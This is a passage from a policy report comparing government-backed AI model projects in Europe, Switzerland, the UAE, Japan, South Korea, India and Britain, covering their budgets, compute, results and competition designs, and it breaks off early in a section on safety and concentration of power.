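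The allocation of computing time is generous for research, even if EFAI divides it among the four main topics in the February document, but it is far too small to match the frontier. Including the value of that time, EFAI would have only about 4% of the annual budget proposed for CERN for AI.

EFAI's plans appear in the official announcement under the heading "Beyond Large Language Models". EFAI will pursue projects that are too long-term for venture capital and need more computing and engineering than a university can provide. It will practise open science, keep talented researchers in Europe, and help create start-ups.

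EFAI is therefore mainly a bet on a different technical approach, and it would be unfair to judge it as a failed attempt to copy Anthropic. If EFAI publishes a breakthrough, however, an American lab with a hundred times as many chips can use it within weeks. Europe would keep the people who made the discovery and understand it best, which gives new companies an advantage, though not always a lasting one. The International Center for Future Generations had wanted the initiative to focus on security-sensitive work best done in-house, which full openness makes difficult.

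EFAI won't have a conventional product to sell. Its income will depend on governments and partners renewing their support around 2032, probably before most of its long-term research has proved useful. A small stake in each start-up it creates might help, but only if EFAI keeps the shares for years.

### Smaller bets in Britain and a company in Japan

Britain has chosen a much smaller version of the same idea. It has set aside £40 million for a lab that will do fundamental research on the weaknesses of today's models, such as confidently stating false things. At the rates Leicht expects to pay, this would employ seven to ten senior researchers for one year. On university salaries, it could support a few dozen people for several years. That is enough to test some original ideas, and if they all fail, Britain will have lost very little. The lab will need another organisation to turn any success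 into a large model.

In December 2025, Japanese newspapers reported that the government would support a new AI company formed by SoftBank, Preferred Networks and other domestic firms. The company, Noetra, began full-scale research within a year of those reports. It moved faster than EFAI partly because only one government had to agree, and partly because its shareholders lent it engineers who had already built models. Lending engineers also avoided most of the difficulty over pay, since the shareholders can keep paying them.

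Noetra also has likely customers, because many of its shareholders are manufacturers that want AI for their own factories and products. A lab that belongs to seven states and publishes its results can't easily copy this arrangement. But Noetra's borrowed engineers may leave when their employers need them back, perhaps before Noetra's own cluster is running.

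## What have public labs and research consortia built so far?

EFAI won't start work until 2027, so it has no results to judge. But public bodies have been training large language models since at least 2022, when more than a thousand researchers used a French public supercomputer to build BLOOM. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index of government-backed projects outside the United States and China, lists 184 projects up to June 2026. About a third are meant to produce models. Of these, 21 train a model from scratch, more than twice as many as at the end of 2024. Most of the others fine-tune a foreign open-weight model. Taiwan, for example, spent $7.4 million adapting Meta's Llama to traditional Chinese, according to Lawfare.

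All the from-scratch models in the index are far behind the frontier, and about two-thirds have fewer than 70 billion parameters, according to CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026). This is limited evidence about public labs because the index also covers private companies with government backing, such as SK Telecom, whose 519-billion-parameter model is one of the largest. Companies and public bodies are both behind, so the index can't show which does better with the same resources.

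Two other reviews reach similar conclusions about national strategies as a whole. Woodward and Rogoyski think no state outside the United States and China is on a credible path to independent frontier capability. They find the stronger programmes instead give a country real control over how it uses AI. Joshi (2026), in *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI*, calls this "managed interdependence". Her main example is a supercomputer in India that combines Emirati money, American chips and Indian rules on data.

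The table compares four of the best-known public projects.

| | Apertus | OpenEuroLLM | Falcon 180B | K2 Think |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Builder** | ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) | 20 universities, computing centres and companies | Technology Innovation Institute (TII), Abu Dhabi | Mohamed bin Zayed University of AI (MBZUAI), Abu Dhabi, with G42 |
| **Budget** | Over 10 million GPU-hours, plus university funding | €37.4 million | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
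| **Training compute** | About 6 million GPU-hours on up to 4,096 chips | Time on several public supercomputers | About 7 million GPU-hours on up to 4,096 rented chips | Small, because it adapts an existing model |
| **Staff** | Core team of 17, with 3 leads and 70 contributors | Spread across the partners | 14 authors on the technical paper | One university institute, with G42 |
| **Parameters** | 8 billion and 70 billion | Several sizes planned | 180 billion | 32 billion |
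| **Training data** | 15 trillion tokens (word fragments) in 1,811 languages | Text in the EU's official languages and some others | 3.5 trillion tokens, mostly from the web | Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 model, plus worked reasoning problems |
| **Release** | September 2025 | Final models planned for 2028 | September 2023 | September 2025 |

### Apertus

CSCS granted more than 10 million GPU-hours to Apertus and related research, according to EPFL AI Center's *Apertus*. This computing time is worth $26–29 million at the hourly rate implied by Leicht's chip prices.

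The Apertus team set itself unusually strict rules about data. Website owners can use a file called robots.txt to tell AI companies not to collect their pages. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) reports that the team also applied the opt-outs in force in January 2025 to web pages collected earlier. To stop the model from reciting its sources, the training software skipped a fixed selection of tokens in each passage, which worked even for passages the model had seen 128 times.

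About 40 per cent of the training text is in languages other than English. Pretraining covered 1,811 languages, but post-training covered only 149.

The developers ran into many problems that an experienced lab would already have solved. Slow storage held up the chips, and faults in a graphics driver and the Linux operating system crashed machines. Once they had fixed these, Hernández-Cano and colleagues estimated that training the larger model would take about 90 days on 4,096 chips, or 8.8 million GPU-hours. They counted 6 million for the main run, so overheads such as restarts would take up about a third of the time. Meta lost less than a tenth of its time on Llama 3, with four times as many chips, though the two teams may count overheads differently.

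Some early users called Apertus "unusable". Federico Magnolfi of Artificialy, a Swiss AI company that works with the model, told Ibrahim (2026), in *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*, that it was about two years behind the best American models. His estimate is the closest thing to an independent score at release. In the Apertus team's own tests, the 70-billion-parameter version scored well below open-weight models of similar size in programming, mathematics and reasoning. The German technology site heise, in *Apertus tested*, agreed that it couldn't compete with the leading models, but placed it among the few whose developers publish everything.

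Apertus's stated aim is to give organisations a trustworthy model they can inspect and adapt, and Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, says it was never meant to compete with companies' frontier models. It has met its aim fairly well. The canton of Ticino fine-tuned it to translate confidential documents, and CNAS reports that the fine-tuned model beats Llama Scout, one of Meta's models. The Basel news site Bajour runs it locally to search years of parliamentary transcripts, according to CSCS (2026). Singapore's national AI programme built a version for South-East Asian languages. Ibrahim reports more than four million downloads, but the project's community lead knows of only about 70 outside deployments, a figure that is probably a better guide to its use.

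Liip, a Zurich agency, tested Apertus in a tool for answering residents' questions but has not used it for any client. Its main complaint is that the sources given to Apertus don't support parts of the model's answers.

The team released Apertus 1.5 on 24 July 2026. The update improves the model's reasoning and lets it handle images and sound. Liip found version 1.5's answers more useful, though still behind those of commercial models. Apertus 2.0 is due in 2027.

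### OpenEuroLLM and Spain's ALIA

OpenEuroLLM began in February 2025 with 20 partners and a three-year plan. Charles University in Prague leads it with Silo AI, a Finnish company owned by the American chipmaker AMD. The EU pays a little over half of the €37.4 million budget. The project aims to build a family of open models that work in all the EU's official languages and comply with EU law, so it too should not be judged against frontier models.

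In 2025 the OpenEuroLLM partners published small reference models of about two billion parameters, mainly useful for comparing training data in different languages. Apertus came out seven months after OpenEuroLLM started, but the Swiss initiative behind it had begun more than a year before OpenEuroLLM, in late 2023, and had far fewer organisations to coordinate. EuroLLM, a separate EU-supported project with about half as many partners as OpenEuroLLM, released a nine-billion-parameter model in December 2024.

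Spain assigned the development of its national model to a single institution, the Barcelona Supercomputing Center, which runs the MareNostrum 5 supercomputer. In January 2025 the centre released ALIA-40B, a 40-billion-parameter model trained on text in 35 European languages. The first release had no post-training, so a ministry could not use it as released. ALIA is evidence that a public computing centre can complete a long training run, but weaker evidence that it can deliver a finished product.

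### Falcon and K2

Abu Dhabi's government funds two lines of models at separate institutions. TII, a state research centre, builds Falcon, and MBZUAI, a university, builds K2, which is unrelated to Moonshot's Kimi K2.

With Falcon, TII came closer to the frontier than any other public lab has. It rented its chips from Amazon and hired several engineers from LightOn, a French AI company. When Falcon 180B came out in September 2023, it scored 68.7 on the model-sharing site Hugging Face's ranking of open models, ahead of Meta's Llama 2 at 67.4. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, it scored about 70 per cent, level with GPT-3.5. GPT-4, the best model at the time, scored 86 per cent.

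Falcon led open models for about two months, until the Chinese start-up 01.AI overtook it in November with a model less than a fifth of its size. Falcon 180B was also awkward to use, because running it took about eight data-centre chips. TII then turned to much smaller models. Lawfare lists about 256 chips for training a later one, and the largest version of Falcon 3, released in December 2024, had ten billion parameters. This was a reasonable choice, because small models are more useful to most customers, but it meant that TII stopped competing to build the best open model.

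The K2 line has a more uneven record. In May 2024, MBZUAI and its partners released a fully documented 65-billion-parameter model and said that it beat Llama 2, which was then almost a year old. In September 2025, the university and G42, an Emirati technology company, said that K2 Think matched much larger reasoning models. Chavez (2026) points out in *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* that this flagship of Emirati AI was built on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5.

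Researchers at ETH Zurich then found that about half of the problems in one of the mathematics tests had also been in K2 Think's training data. They reported that other open models of similar size did better under fairer conditions. ETH helps build Apertus, so it isn't wholly disinterested, but anyone can check the overlap. MBZUAI has since trained a 70-billion-parameter model from scratch. In January 2026 it released a new K2 Think based on that model, so K2 Think no longer depends on Alibaba.

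Falcon suggests that state ownership is not itself the obstacle. A state institute in Abu Dhabi with enough money, rented chips and a small experienced team built a model that was, for two months, the best open one in the world. But Abu Dhabi is an unusually easy case because its rulers don't have to defend salaries or a contract with Amazon in parliament, as a coalition of European states would.

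Falcon doesn't show whether a state lab can stay near the frontier, because Abu Dhabi never funded one on the necessary scale. It can't have been short of money. Joshi cites reports that the United Arab Emirates has spent $148 billion on AI at home and abroad since the start of 2024. Much of this went into data centres and American companies, spending she describes as a kind of geopolitical insurance. The country seems to have preferred buying shares in other labs to building a frontier lab of its own.

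### Why the results differ

Training a model like Apertus takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token of text. For 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, that comes to 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, close to the detailed estimate of 6.74 × 10²⁴ by Hernández-Cano and colleagues. The same method allows a rough comparison between public models and the largest known training run when each came out. The figures for GPT-4 and Grok 4 are estimates by Epoch AI.

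| Public model | Release | Operations (× 10²⁴) | Largest known run at the time (× 10²⁴) | Public model's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | July 2022 | 0.4 | Google's PaLM: 2.5 | 15% |
| Falcon 180B | September 2023 | 3.8 | GPT-4: 21 | 18% |
| Apertus 70B | September 2025 | 6.7 | Grok 4: 500 | 1.3% |

Apertus was trained with more compute than Falcon 180B, but only about 1/75 as much as the leading model of its time. Public computing budgets have grown, but much more slowly than private ones.

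Even so, Apertus should probably have performed better. If the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months, it falls to an eighth in two years. Apertus's 6.7 units in 2025 would then be equivalent to over 50 in 2023, more than twice what GPT-4 used. The halving rate is only an average, but a two-year lag suggests that something besides compute held Apertus back.

Post-training is the most likely candidate. Companies now spend heavily on reinforcement learning, particularly for programming and mathematics. Hernández-Cano and colleagues list it as future work, so the first Apertus was trained without it, and programming and mathematics are among that model's weakest subjects. Mistral's Large 4 took slightly fewer GPU-hours to train than Apertus, although on newer chips and a year later, and it improved greatly with three weeks of reinforcement learning.

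Data restrictions may reduce performance less than people assume. Leslie Teo of AI Singapore told Ibrahim that being fully open rules out some training data and so lowers performance. But when Swiss researchers tested this on small models, respecting website opt-outs made almost no difference to general knowledge, though it did hurt performance in specialised fields such as medicine, where a few publishers own much of the best text. The restrictions probably have a larger effect in post-training, because the Apertus team also rejected examples with unsuitable licences, while less careful developers can train on a stronger model's answers. Using so much non-English text also lowers scores on English tests, though the project set out to be multilingual.

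A consortium can apparently work if it leaves the large training run to one team with one cluster, so the number of partners matters less than critics of consortia suggest. BLOOM had over a thousand contributors but finished its training run in under four months because a small core group ran it on dedicated chips. Similarly, Apertus had a core team from two universities, and CSCS gave the run its own section of the Alps supercomputer, with spare machines ready to replace broken ones. OpenEuroLLM, by contrast, has to apply for time on machines in several countries and adapt its software to each.

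Salaries affect who stays as well as who joins. Doctoral students and other junior researchers did much of the work on Apertus, which gave them a rare opportunity to train a large model. *Compliant by design*, from the Swiss Academy of Engineering Sciences (SATW), lists training such specialists among the project's main purposes. If a company then hires them, the country may still benefit, but the next Apertus project has fewer people who know how to build the model. Money doesn't fully solve this problem. Three of Falcon's engineers left in 2023 to found their own company in Paris. Shortly afterwards, TII turned to smaller models, although their departure may not have been the reason.

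A public model also needs a budget after its first release. BLOOM never had a successor of the same size. The Apertus team told ti&m, a Swiss software company, that it planned two releases a year, but its first update took almost eleven months. At launch, the model's knowledge ended in spring 2024, so it was already well over a year out of date. Apertus already uses a large share of Switzerland's public computing time, and its community lead admits that people disagree about whether it should.

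Companies also learn from their customers every day, but the Apertus team got its first direct feedback from real-world use only in September 2026, when the Swiss company Proton added the model to its Lumo assistant (Anchisi, 2026, *Apertus partners with Proton's Lumo AI assistant*). Until then, it had to rely mostly on benchmarks and on what other organisations chose to report.

### What public models offer that companies don't

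Ticino's translators need a model that can run on the canton's own machines, as any open-weight model can. Apertus also covers Switzerland's languages better, including Romansh, which has too few speakers to interest most companies.

The published training data matters more to people who have to check the model. A hospital can check whether a medical test's questions were in the training data, which would make a high score meaningless. EPFL researchers have used Apertus as one basis for MeditronFO, a fully open system for building medical models. The ETH researchers were able to show what was wrong with K2 Think's scores because its training data was public. Outsiders cannot run the same check on Anthropic's or OpenAI's models.

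Publishing everything doesn't guarantee that the documentation is clear. *Apertus v1.5*, an assessment by the Dublin research group AIAL, gave the developers' summary of their training data a C for transparency and a C+ for usefulness, partly because the summary mentions automated collection of web pages without explaining how it worked. The grades cover only the summary. A specialist can learn more from the published scripts, but most officials will read the summary.

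Public projects could also keep open models available if companies stop releasing them. Of the 25 projects in the CNAS index that name the model they adapted, 14 used Meta's Llama. Chavez warns that Meta and Alibaba are becoming more reluctant to publish their best models. In his count, 43 of 50 government-backed model projects had released their weights or promised to. These models would be a poor replacement for Kimi K3.1 Pro in programming or cyber defence, but they could give a small country a model to fine-tune for its schools.

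Non-profits, as well as states, can produce fully open models. The Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit founded by Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, publishes the weights, code and training data of its OLMo models. But the institute decides which languages to prioritise, and it has put most of its effort into English.

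## Should a government pick one vehicle or let several compete?

Switzerland and Spain each gave the job of building a national model to a team they had already chosen. A government that can't tell which team is best can pay several to start, compare their models after some months, and keep funding the better ones. South Korea has done this with some of its largest technology companies since 2025. In October 2026 its government concluded that a frontier model needs a different approach, but it kept the competition going.

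### What a competition costs in compute

Officials can learn little from a written proposal about whether a team can keep thousands of chips working or recover from a failed run. They find out when the team trains a model. A staged competition lets them wait for that evidence before choosing, but the losing teams use chips that the winner could have had.

Suppose a government can rent 5,000 chips for two years and five teams apply. The table compares three ways of dividing the chips. The delays are again based on the assumption that the compute needed to match a given model halves every eight months, so a team with half as much compute can match it eight months later.

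| Plan | Chips for the winning team | Share of all the computing | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| One team for both years | 5,000 throughout | 100% | None |
| Five teams in the first year, two in the second | 1,000, then 2,500 | 35% | About 12 months |
| Five teams for three months, then one | 1,000, then 5,000 | 90% | About 1 month |

Suppose that only one of the five teams is capable, and that officials choosing from proposals have a 40 per cent chance of picking it. If they instead run a year-long competition and keep two teams, they have a 90 per cent chance of keeping the capable one. The competition is the better choice if a model that arrives a year late is worth more than about 44 per cent as much as one that arrives on time (0.4 divided by 0.9). A translation model for hospitals would easily keep that much of its value, but a frontier model almost certainly would not.

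The three-month trial sets the winner back so little that it is worth running even if it only slightly improves the officials' odds of choosing the right team. However, a team that does well with 1,000 chips for three months can still fail with 5,000.

### South Korea's five teams

South Korea's science ministry launched its competition in June 2025. The target was at least 95 per cent of the performance of the world's leading models, according to *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (Nam, 2026). That August the ministry chose five consortia and pledged about 530 billion won ($390 million). Their leaders were Naver Cloud, from the country's main search company; the phone company SK Telecom; LG AI Research; NC AI, from a games company; and the start-up Upstage. The original plan, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis, was to drop one team about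 every six months until two remained at the end of 2026, then give both more resources for 2027.

Much of the support comes as chips. The ministry raised each team's allocation from about 768 Nvidia B200 chips in the first half of 2026 to about 1,000 in the second, according to *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* (Lee, 2026). Renting 1,000 chips for six months costs about 40 billion won ($30 million) per team, according to an official quoted in *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침"* (안, 2026). Running 1,000 chips for six months provides 4.4 million GPU-hours, less than Mistral used for the main training run of Large 4, and the Korean teams have to fit their experiments into that total as well.

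In both evaluations so far, benchmarks have counted for 40 of the 100 points, and expert and user judgements have counted for the other 60. In January 2026 LG came first in all three benchmark evaluations, according to Digital Today, and NC AI came last overall. The ministry eliminated NC AI as planned, and also eliminated Naver Cloud because it failed the independence test.

### The dispute over building from scratch

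The ministry's guidance required a domestic developer to do everything from designing the model to pretraining it. A fine-tuned foreign model did not qualify, Digital Today reports, however well it performed. Naver had pretrained its own language model, but it used encoders from Alibaba's Qwen family to handle images and sound, without changing their weights. An encoder is a separate neural network that turns a picture or a recording into numbers the language model can process.

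According to SemiAnalysis, Naver's defence was that the encoders are separate networks. Whether that is a good defence depends on the purpose of the independence rule. If the rule is meant to protect Korea from losing access, the encoders pose little risk, because Alibaba can't take back weights Naver has already downloaded. But if Korea wants people who can build every part of a modern model, borrowing an encoder means they miss the experience of building one.

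In June, five months after its elimination, Naver presented its own vision encoder in *Seeing and hearing the field for ourselves* (2026). The elimination may have prompted the work, but the speed suggests Naver could have complied in time if the ministry had made clear at the start that encoders counted.

Upstage faced a more serious accusation in January, when the head of another start-up claimed that Upstage's model reused weights from the Chinese company Zhipu. Upstage opened its training records to inspection, and the accuser apologised. A ministry running a similar competition could require every team to keep such records from the start, which would settle most of these arguments quickly.

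According to Asia Business Daily's *Fate Determined by Originality Criteria* (2026), eliminated teams had ten days to object and could apply for the place the ministry had reopened. Naver and NC AI chose not to apply, and Motif Technologies took the place in February.

### Motif's rise and elimination

By August, Motif's model had the highest score in the competition on a widely used international index. It scored 47, compared with 37 for Upstage, 35 for SK Telecom and 31 for LG, as Lee reports in *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* (2026). The ministry ranked it tenth in the world and first outside the United States and China.

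Under the scoring rules, each index point was worth about a quarter of a mark, so Motif's 16-point lead over LG became about four marks out of 100. LG more than made that up in the expert and user scores, and the ministry dropped Motif. Some people had also suspected developers of tuning models to the tests. The ministry asked Artificial Analysis, which runs the index, to check. The firm found no evidence of systematic memorisation.

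Motif's rise is good evidence for holding a competition. Motif was not one of the original five teams, and officials choosing a single champion in 2025 would have been very unlikely to choose it. They might well have picked LG, which led every benchmark evaluation in January but had the lowest score on the international index seven months later. However, the ministry then dropped the team that had done best on the measure closest to its original target. A competition can reveal a strong team only to the extent that its rules reward the strength the government wants.

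Eliminated companies could still win public work. In September a consortium led by Naver Cloud won a government project to build a cybersecurity model (The Korea Herald, *Naver Cloud selected for govt.-backed cybersecurity AI model project*, 2026). *독파모 그 후…네이버·NC AI·모티프, 각자의 길에서 도약한다* (남, 2026) describes the three eliminated companies applying what they had learned to fields such as defence, shipbuilding and robotics. The money spent on losing teams was therefore not all wasted, though vice minister Ryu Je-myung admitted that the competition "created a stigma for companies that were eliminated".

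### Why Korea added a concentrated project

Critics had complained that the competition took too long to choose a winner and spread chips too thinly early on (서, 2026, *과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조*). By September the ministry was reviewing the whole project. Science minister Bae Kyung-hoon had already said its evaluation system was "lagging behind global standards".

On 2 October Ryu announced a separate frontier project. The government would invest 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) in return for shares, and companies would have to add private money, Nam reports in *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (2026). About 3.9 trillion won would pay for 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, or around $290,000 per chip, and 800 billion would pay for training data. The per-chip figure is about three times Leicht's price for the previous generation, which includes the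 building. A new generation would not normally triple the price, so the 3.9 trillion presumably covers more than the chips.

At the same press briefing, Ryu said that companies and experts agreed that Korea had to concentrate its resources, and that 1,000 chips per team were not enough to keep up with the frontier (안, 2026, *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진"*). The companies have an obvious interest in a larger programme, but they are right that the allocation is small. Dividing the chips between teams explains only part of the shortage. The three remaining teams have about 3,000 chips between them, while Mistral, a European company far behind the frontier, trained Large 4 on 3,800. Even if Korea had given all its chips to one team this autumn, that team would have had fewer than Mistral. The new project's bigger budget will probably help more than the end of sharing.

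Ryu says matching the richest American companies is unrealistic and hopes instead to come close to the best Chinese open models. The project is therefore a fast follower, despite its name. Anyone can download those Chinese models, but the ministry wants to build its own, mainly for national security and cyber defence.

The ministry's first idea was to give the work to the competition's two winners. But Bae told parliament that going from 1,000 chips per company to more than 10,000 would look like favouritism, as 서 reports in *배경훈 "프론티어 AI, 대통령 지시 아냐…SPC 설립도 미확정"* (2026). The ministry therefore chose an open call and decided to buy shares instead of giving grants.

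The open call is fairer to Naver and Motif, which can now apply, and it lets the government correct any mistake it made in August. But it makes entering the competition look less worthwhile in hindsight, because the finalists have spent well over a year submitting models for judgement and a company that never entered could get ten times as many chips. Ryu is considering giving the two winners some kind of preference, although he doesn't want it to distort the choice.

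The project's size has also raised worries about favouritism. Opposition lawmaker Park Jeong-ha put the total at 16 trillion won ($12 billion), including 11 trillion from private investors, and warned that a single company with so much capital would enjoy a monopoly privilege. He complained that the ministry had not even handed over the document proposing the project. Bae replied that it had provided everything on record but that some planning meetings had no minutes. In the competition, by contrast, the scores were published, so Motif could dispute them.

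### Where the Korean project stands in December 2026

Parliament passed the 2027 budget on 2 December. It includes 4.6 trillion won for chips, data and skilled staff to start developing a top-tier model (박, 2026, *과기정통부 내년 예산 29.7조 확정...AI에 9.4조 투입*). The ministry had planned to invite applications as soon as the budget passed and choose around February which applicants to invest in (이, 2026, *정부, 4.7조 '프론티어 AI' 12월 공모…내년 2월 출자 대상 뽑는다*).

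LG, SK Telecom and Upstage are still competing for two final places, which the ministry also expects to decide in February. The winners can join the frontier project or take 1,000 chips each through 2027 to adapt their models for industry. The frontier project should begin in March. In late October the ministry had not decided whether to create a new company for it.

*Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026) quotes two academics who doubt that Korea needs both programmes. Lee Seong-yeob of Korea University expects companies and public bodies to choose the frontier model if it succeeds, which would leave the older project with little purpose. Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University wants the government to avoid paying twice for the same datasets. Bae argues that many industries need cheaper, faster or more specialised models. He has a point, but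 an industry could also get such models by fine-tuning whatever the frontier project produces.

Others want the government to focus more on customers. In *AI에 9.4조원 쏟는 정부…업계 "국산 AI 구매·활용도 중요"* (김, 2026), computer scientist Ko Byoung-chul says the state should be the first customer for Korean AI services and leave most public chatbots to private firms. He also wants it to reserve some chips for smaller companies and universities. The government has started on the first of these ideas with a 250-billion-won scheme to offer everyone a chatbot built on Korean models. It chose consortia led by Kakao, SK Telecom and KT to run the service and expects capacity for ten million daily users. The companies will then be able to learn whether the public likes the service, which a panel of judges could not tell them.

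### Germany, the EU, India and Britain compared

Other programmes also support several developers or choose among them, but they differ in what happens to the teams afterwards.

| Programme | Teams | Main criteria | Support | Results so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea's competition | Five, falling to two | Benchmarks, expert reviews and user tests | About 1,000 chips per team in the latest round | Several large models; three teams left |
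| SPRIND Next Frontier AI | Up to ten, falling to three | New approach, work plan, team and economic viability | About €3 million per team at first, rising to €26.5 million in total for a finalist | Winners due in autumn 2028 |
| EU Frontier AI Grand Challenge | One winner | More than 400 billion parameters, open release, track record | Up to 2.5% of EuroHPC's capacity for a year | EUROPA chosen in June 2026 |
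| IndiaAI Mission | Twelve by September 2025 | Team, approach, milestones, uses and financial viability | Varies; Sarvam got 4,096 chips for six months | Sarvam models of 30 and 105 billion parameters |
| UK Sovereign AI Fund | A growing portfolio | Investment on market terms | Up to £10 million and 1 million GPU-hours per company | Cosine developing Lumen Sovereign |

**Germany.** SPRIND wants to create at least three European frontier labs within five to seven years. Its announcement, *Leapfrogging Our Way to European Sovereignty in AI* (2025), promised teams compute, technical support and help with building a company, starting in July 2026. The payments per team are about €3 million in the first stage, €8 million in the second and €15.5 million in the third. If SPRIND starts with ten teams, keeps six for the second stage and three for the third, the payments would total €124.5 million,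 almost exactly the €125 million budget.

Even the final payment would buy fewer than 200 chips at Leicht's prices, so a finalist could not train a large conventional model. But SPRIND wants teams to try something other than scaling up existing methods, and small experiments are a reasonable way to find out which ideas deserve more money. Funding ten ideas at once makes more sense here than in Korea, where the teams are building broadly similar models.

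**The European Union.** The Commission ran a single-stage competition, the Grand Challenge, which opened in February 2026. It named the EUROPA consortium the winner on 19 June, only about four months later. But it was judging proposals, whereas the Korean ministry could compare finished models.

According to the European Commission, EUROPA has to build an open-source model that covers all 24 official EU languages and performs "at the forefront of global AI capabilities". The prize looks small for that. EuroHPC's machines have very roughly 55,000 AI chips, so the prize of 2.5 per cent would be about 1,400 chips, or 12 million GPU-hours in a year. Apertus needed 6 million GPU-hours for the main training run of a 70-billion-parameter model. A 400-billion-parameter model trained in the same way on the same amount of text would need about 34 million.

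EUROPA could meet the size requirement at a much lower cost with a design like that of Mistral's Large 4, which uses only a small part of the network for each word fragment. But the parameter count would then no longer be much of a guide to the model's quality, which is a weakness in the Commission's rules.

**India.** The government's IndiaAI Mission has added teams instead of dropping them. In April 2025 it chose the start-up Sarvam and gave it 4,096 Nvidia H100 chips for six months, or about 18 million GPU-hours. That is four times what a Korean team gets in the current half-year, though the Korean chips are newer. The mission added the start-ups Soket AI, Gnani AI and Gan AI in May and eight more developers in September. One of the eight was BharatGen, a university-led project that it promised about 9.9 billion rupees ($110 million).

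Sarvam presented models of 30 and 105 billion parameters in February 2026, both trained from scratch and designed for Indian languages. They are far from the frontier but useful in a country where many people want to speak to a public service in their own language. Several of the other developers work on speech, health or science, so a single contest would have made little sense, since it could have eliminated a good speech model because a chatbot scored higher. The risk is that India will keep adding teams and never give any of them enough resources to build something larger.

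**Britain.** The Sovereign AI Fund works more like a venture capital portfolio. Its £500 million could back 50 companies at £10 million each. The companies face no common test, and the fund has no deadline for dropping any of them. Private investors can accept the failure of most of their start-ups because one big success can pay for the rest. The British fund could make money in the same way, but a one per cent stake in a successful company would not give the government a model it could rely on.

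### Cosine and Lumen Sovereign

Cosine is the fund's most ambitious bet on a British model. The company is about three years old and has around 30 staff. It describes its planned Lumen Sovereign as Britain's first sovereign frontier model and will train it on Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer in Bristol.

The doubts about this plan are mostly about computing time. Cosine's grant of 500,000 GPU-hours would run 57 chips for a year, or all of Isambard-AI's roughly 5,400 chips for less than four days. It is a twelfth of what Apertus needed for its main training run. That is enough to adapt an existing open-weight model thoroughly or train a small one, but not to train a frontier model from scratch. Cosine could buy more computing time, but it would need far more money than the fund normally invests in one company.

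Cosine's answer is to build for particular customers. Eleven organisations, including BT, HSBC, Lloyds, NatWest and BAE Systems, signed memoranda of understanding in June to help shape the model (Constantin, *Cosine rallies UK giants to build a sovereign AI model*, 2026). A bank that explains how it checks for money laundering can help a small team build something useful without much compute. This is a sensible plan for a specialised model, but it is odd to call such a model a frontier one.

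The memoranda are also weaker evidence of progress than the famous names suggest, because such agreements don't normally oblige anyone to buy. A paid contract from one of the banks would be stronger evidence, as would a test in which Lumen Sovereign beat a free open-weight model that the bank had fine-tuned itself. The fund could require either one before giving Cosine more computing time, which would add some of the discipline of a staged competition to its portfolio.

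### What competition does to the state's bargaining position

A government with several teams can enforce its rules. The Korean ministry could eliminate the cloud arm of the country's biggest search company over two borrowed components because four other teams were already working. France would find it very hard to drop Mistral in the same way. Competition also limits the damage when a company turns out to have exaggerated its abilities, since another team can carry on.

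This advantage shrinks as the competition nears its end. With two teams left, each knows the ministry needs it, and both may ask for easier terms. The Korean ministry already consults the remaining teams when it sets the next round's criteria. An independent body could run the tests and keep the questions secret, although the teams would still need to know roughly what they had to build.

Frequent evaluations also change what teams work on. A developer that has to submit a finished model every six months has good reason to avoid a risky new design or a training run that won't finish in time. Longer rounds weaken this incentive but leave chips with weak teams for longer. A government could ease this trade-off by letting teams submit results from small experiments instead of a finished model each time.

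Concentrating everything in one company avoids these problems but requires rival companies to cooperate. LG and SK Telecom have competed for more than a year, and each has its own code, data and customers. If both join the frontier project, their engineers will have to choose between two ways of doing almost everything. They may keep working as two separate teams unless the government also gives someone clear authority over technical decisions.

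### Can a competition end in a large enough programme?

In NASA's cargo programme, the early payments to SpaceX and Orbital led to delivery contracts worth $3.5 billion. Most of the AI competitions do not lead to anything comparable.

SPRIND comes closest, because it plans to help each of its three winners raise up to €1 billion. But private investors would have to provide that money, and SPRIND can't promise they will. If all three winners raised the full amount, their total would be about what Mistral raised in its latest round. AMI Labs and Ineffable Intelligence have each raised about a billion dollars without a public competition, so famous researchers like their founders may not need SPRIND's help. That help is likely to be more useful to good founders whom investors haven't heard of.

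EUROPA's prize covers only one year of computing time. The week Cosine announced its coalition, Prime Minister Keir Starmer pledged £400 million for sovereign compute. At Leicht's prices, that would buy 5,000 to 6,000 chips, which could support one serious British team, but probably not if the government divides them among dozens of start-ups and universities.

Korea is the first of these governments to budget for a much larger frontier project while its competition is still running. The project's 10,000 chips should be enough to train a far better model than any of the three competing teams can now. That is still well short of the 27,500 chips of the same generation that Noetra plans in Japan, and a small fraction of what matching the frontier would require. Korea has also lost time, since the project is due to start 21 months after the competition began, and xAI took only 17 months to go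 from its founding to a near-frontier model.

A government could avoid much of that delay by setting aside the money for the final stage before the first team starts. It could promise the winner 10,000 chips if its model passes private tests within six months, and keep a second team going with perhaps 500 in case the first fails. Every applicant would know what it was competing for, and nobody could later claim that the larger award was created to favour one company. Treasuries dislike committing billions before they have seen results, but they could keep the money if no team was good enough.

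## How does the choice affect safety, security and the concentration of power?

South Korean critics worried that a single frontier project would give one company a monopoly. A lab close to the frontier would pose more serious risks. It might escape proper inspection, have its model weights stolen, give too much power to whoever controls it, or push other developers to cut corners on safety. All four risks depend partly on who builds the model.

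### Another competitor in the race

Developers who fear falling behind have a reason to spend less time testing their models. A state programme adds to that pressure only if the leading labs notice it. A Korean team with 1,000 chips will not make OpenAI hurry, but it might hurry if governments spent half a trillion dollars on catching up, as Leicht proposes.

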